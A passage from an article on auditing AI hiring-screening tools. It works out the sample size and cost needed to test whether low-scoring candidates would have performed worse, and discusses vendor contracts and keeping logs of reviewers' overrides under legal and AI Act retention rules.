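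None of this reveals whether the people below the threshold would have done well in the job. Bana's advice in HCAMag is to advance a small random sample of them from time to time and follow their performance, and to link the screening records to the performance records, which most organisations keep apart. This is the right test, but the sample cannot be very small. Suppose 70% of ordinary hires last a year, and the employer wants to be able to detect that only 55% of low scorers would. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs about

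(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

people in each group, and they have to be hires rather than interviewees. If the low scorers really are worse by that much, 24 more of the 160 will leave within the year. At the $4,000 that a typical US hire cost in 2018, replacing them would cost $96,000. A large call centre could afford this, and might save more by discovering that its threshold was useless. MultiCo, with 100 places a year, could not have done it alone, but a vendor could combine small samples from many clients that hire for similar jobs.

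Bana also advises employers to require vendors by contract to give them selection rates for each position and group. After the ruling on Workday's data, employers should make sure the contract gives them the scores as well.

Recording overrides is cheap by comparison, but employers may hesitate to do it. A log showing that a reviewer almost never disagreed with the software would be useful to a plaintiff. Keeping no log is also risky, since CDF Labor Law warns that a court or agency may infer adverse impact from missing data. The AI Act will require employers to keep the system's own logs for at least six months, which is too short to compare an override with a year's job performance. An employer that wants to learn whether its reviewers help will have to keep the scores, decisions and reasons longer, within the limits of data protection law, and show the results to the people making the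 decisions.
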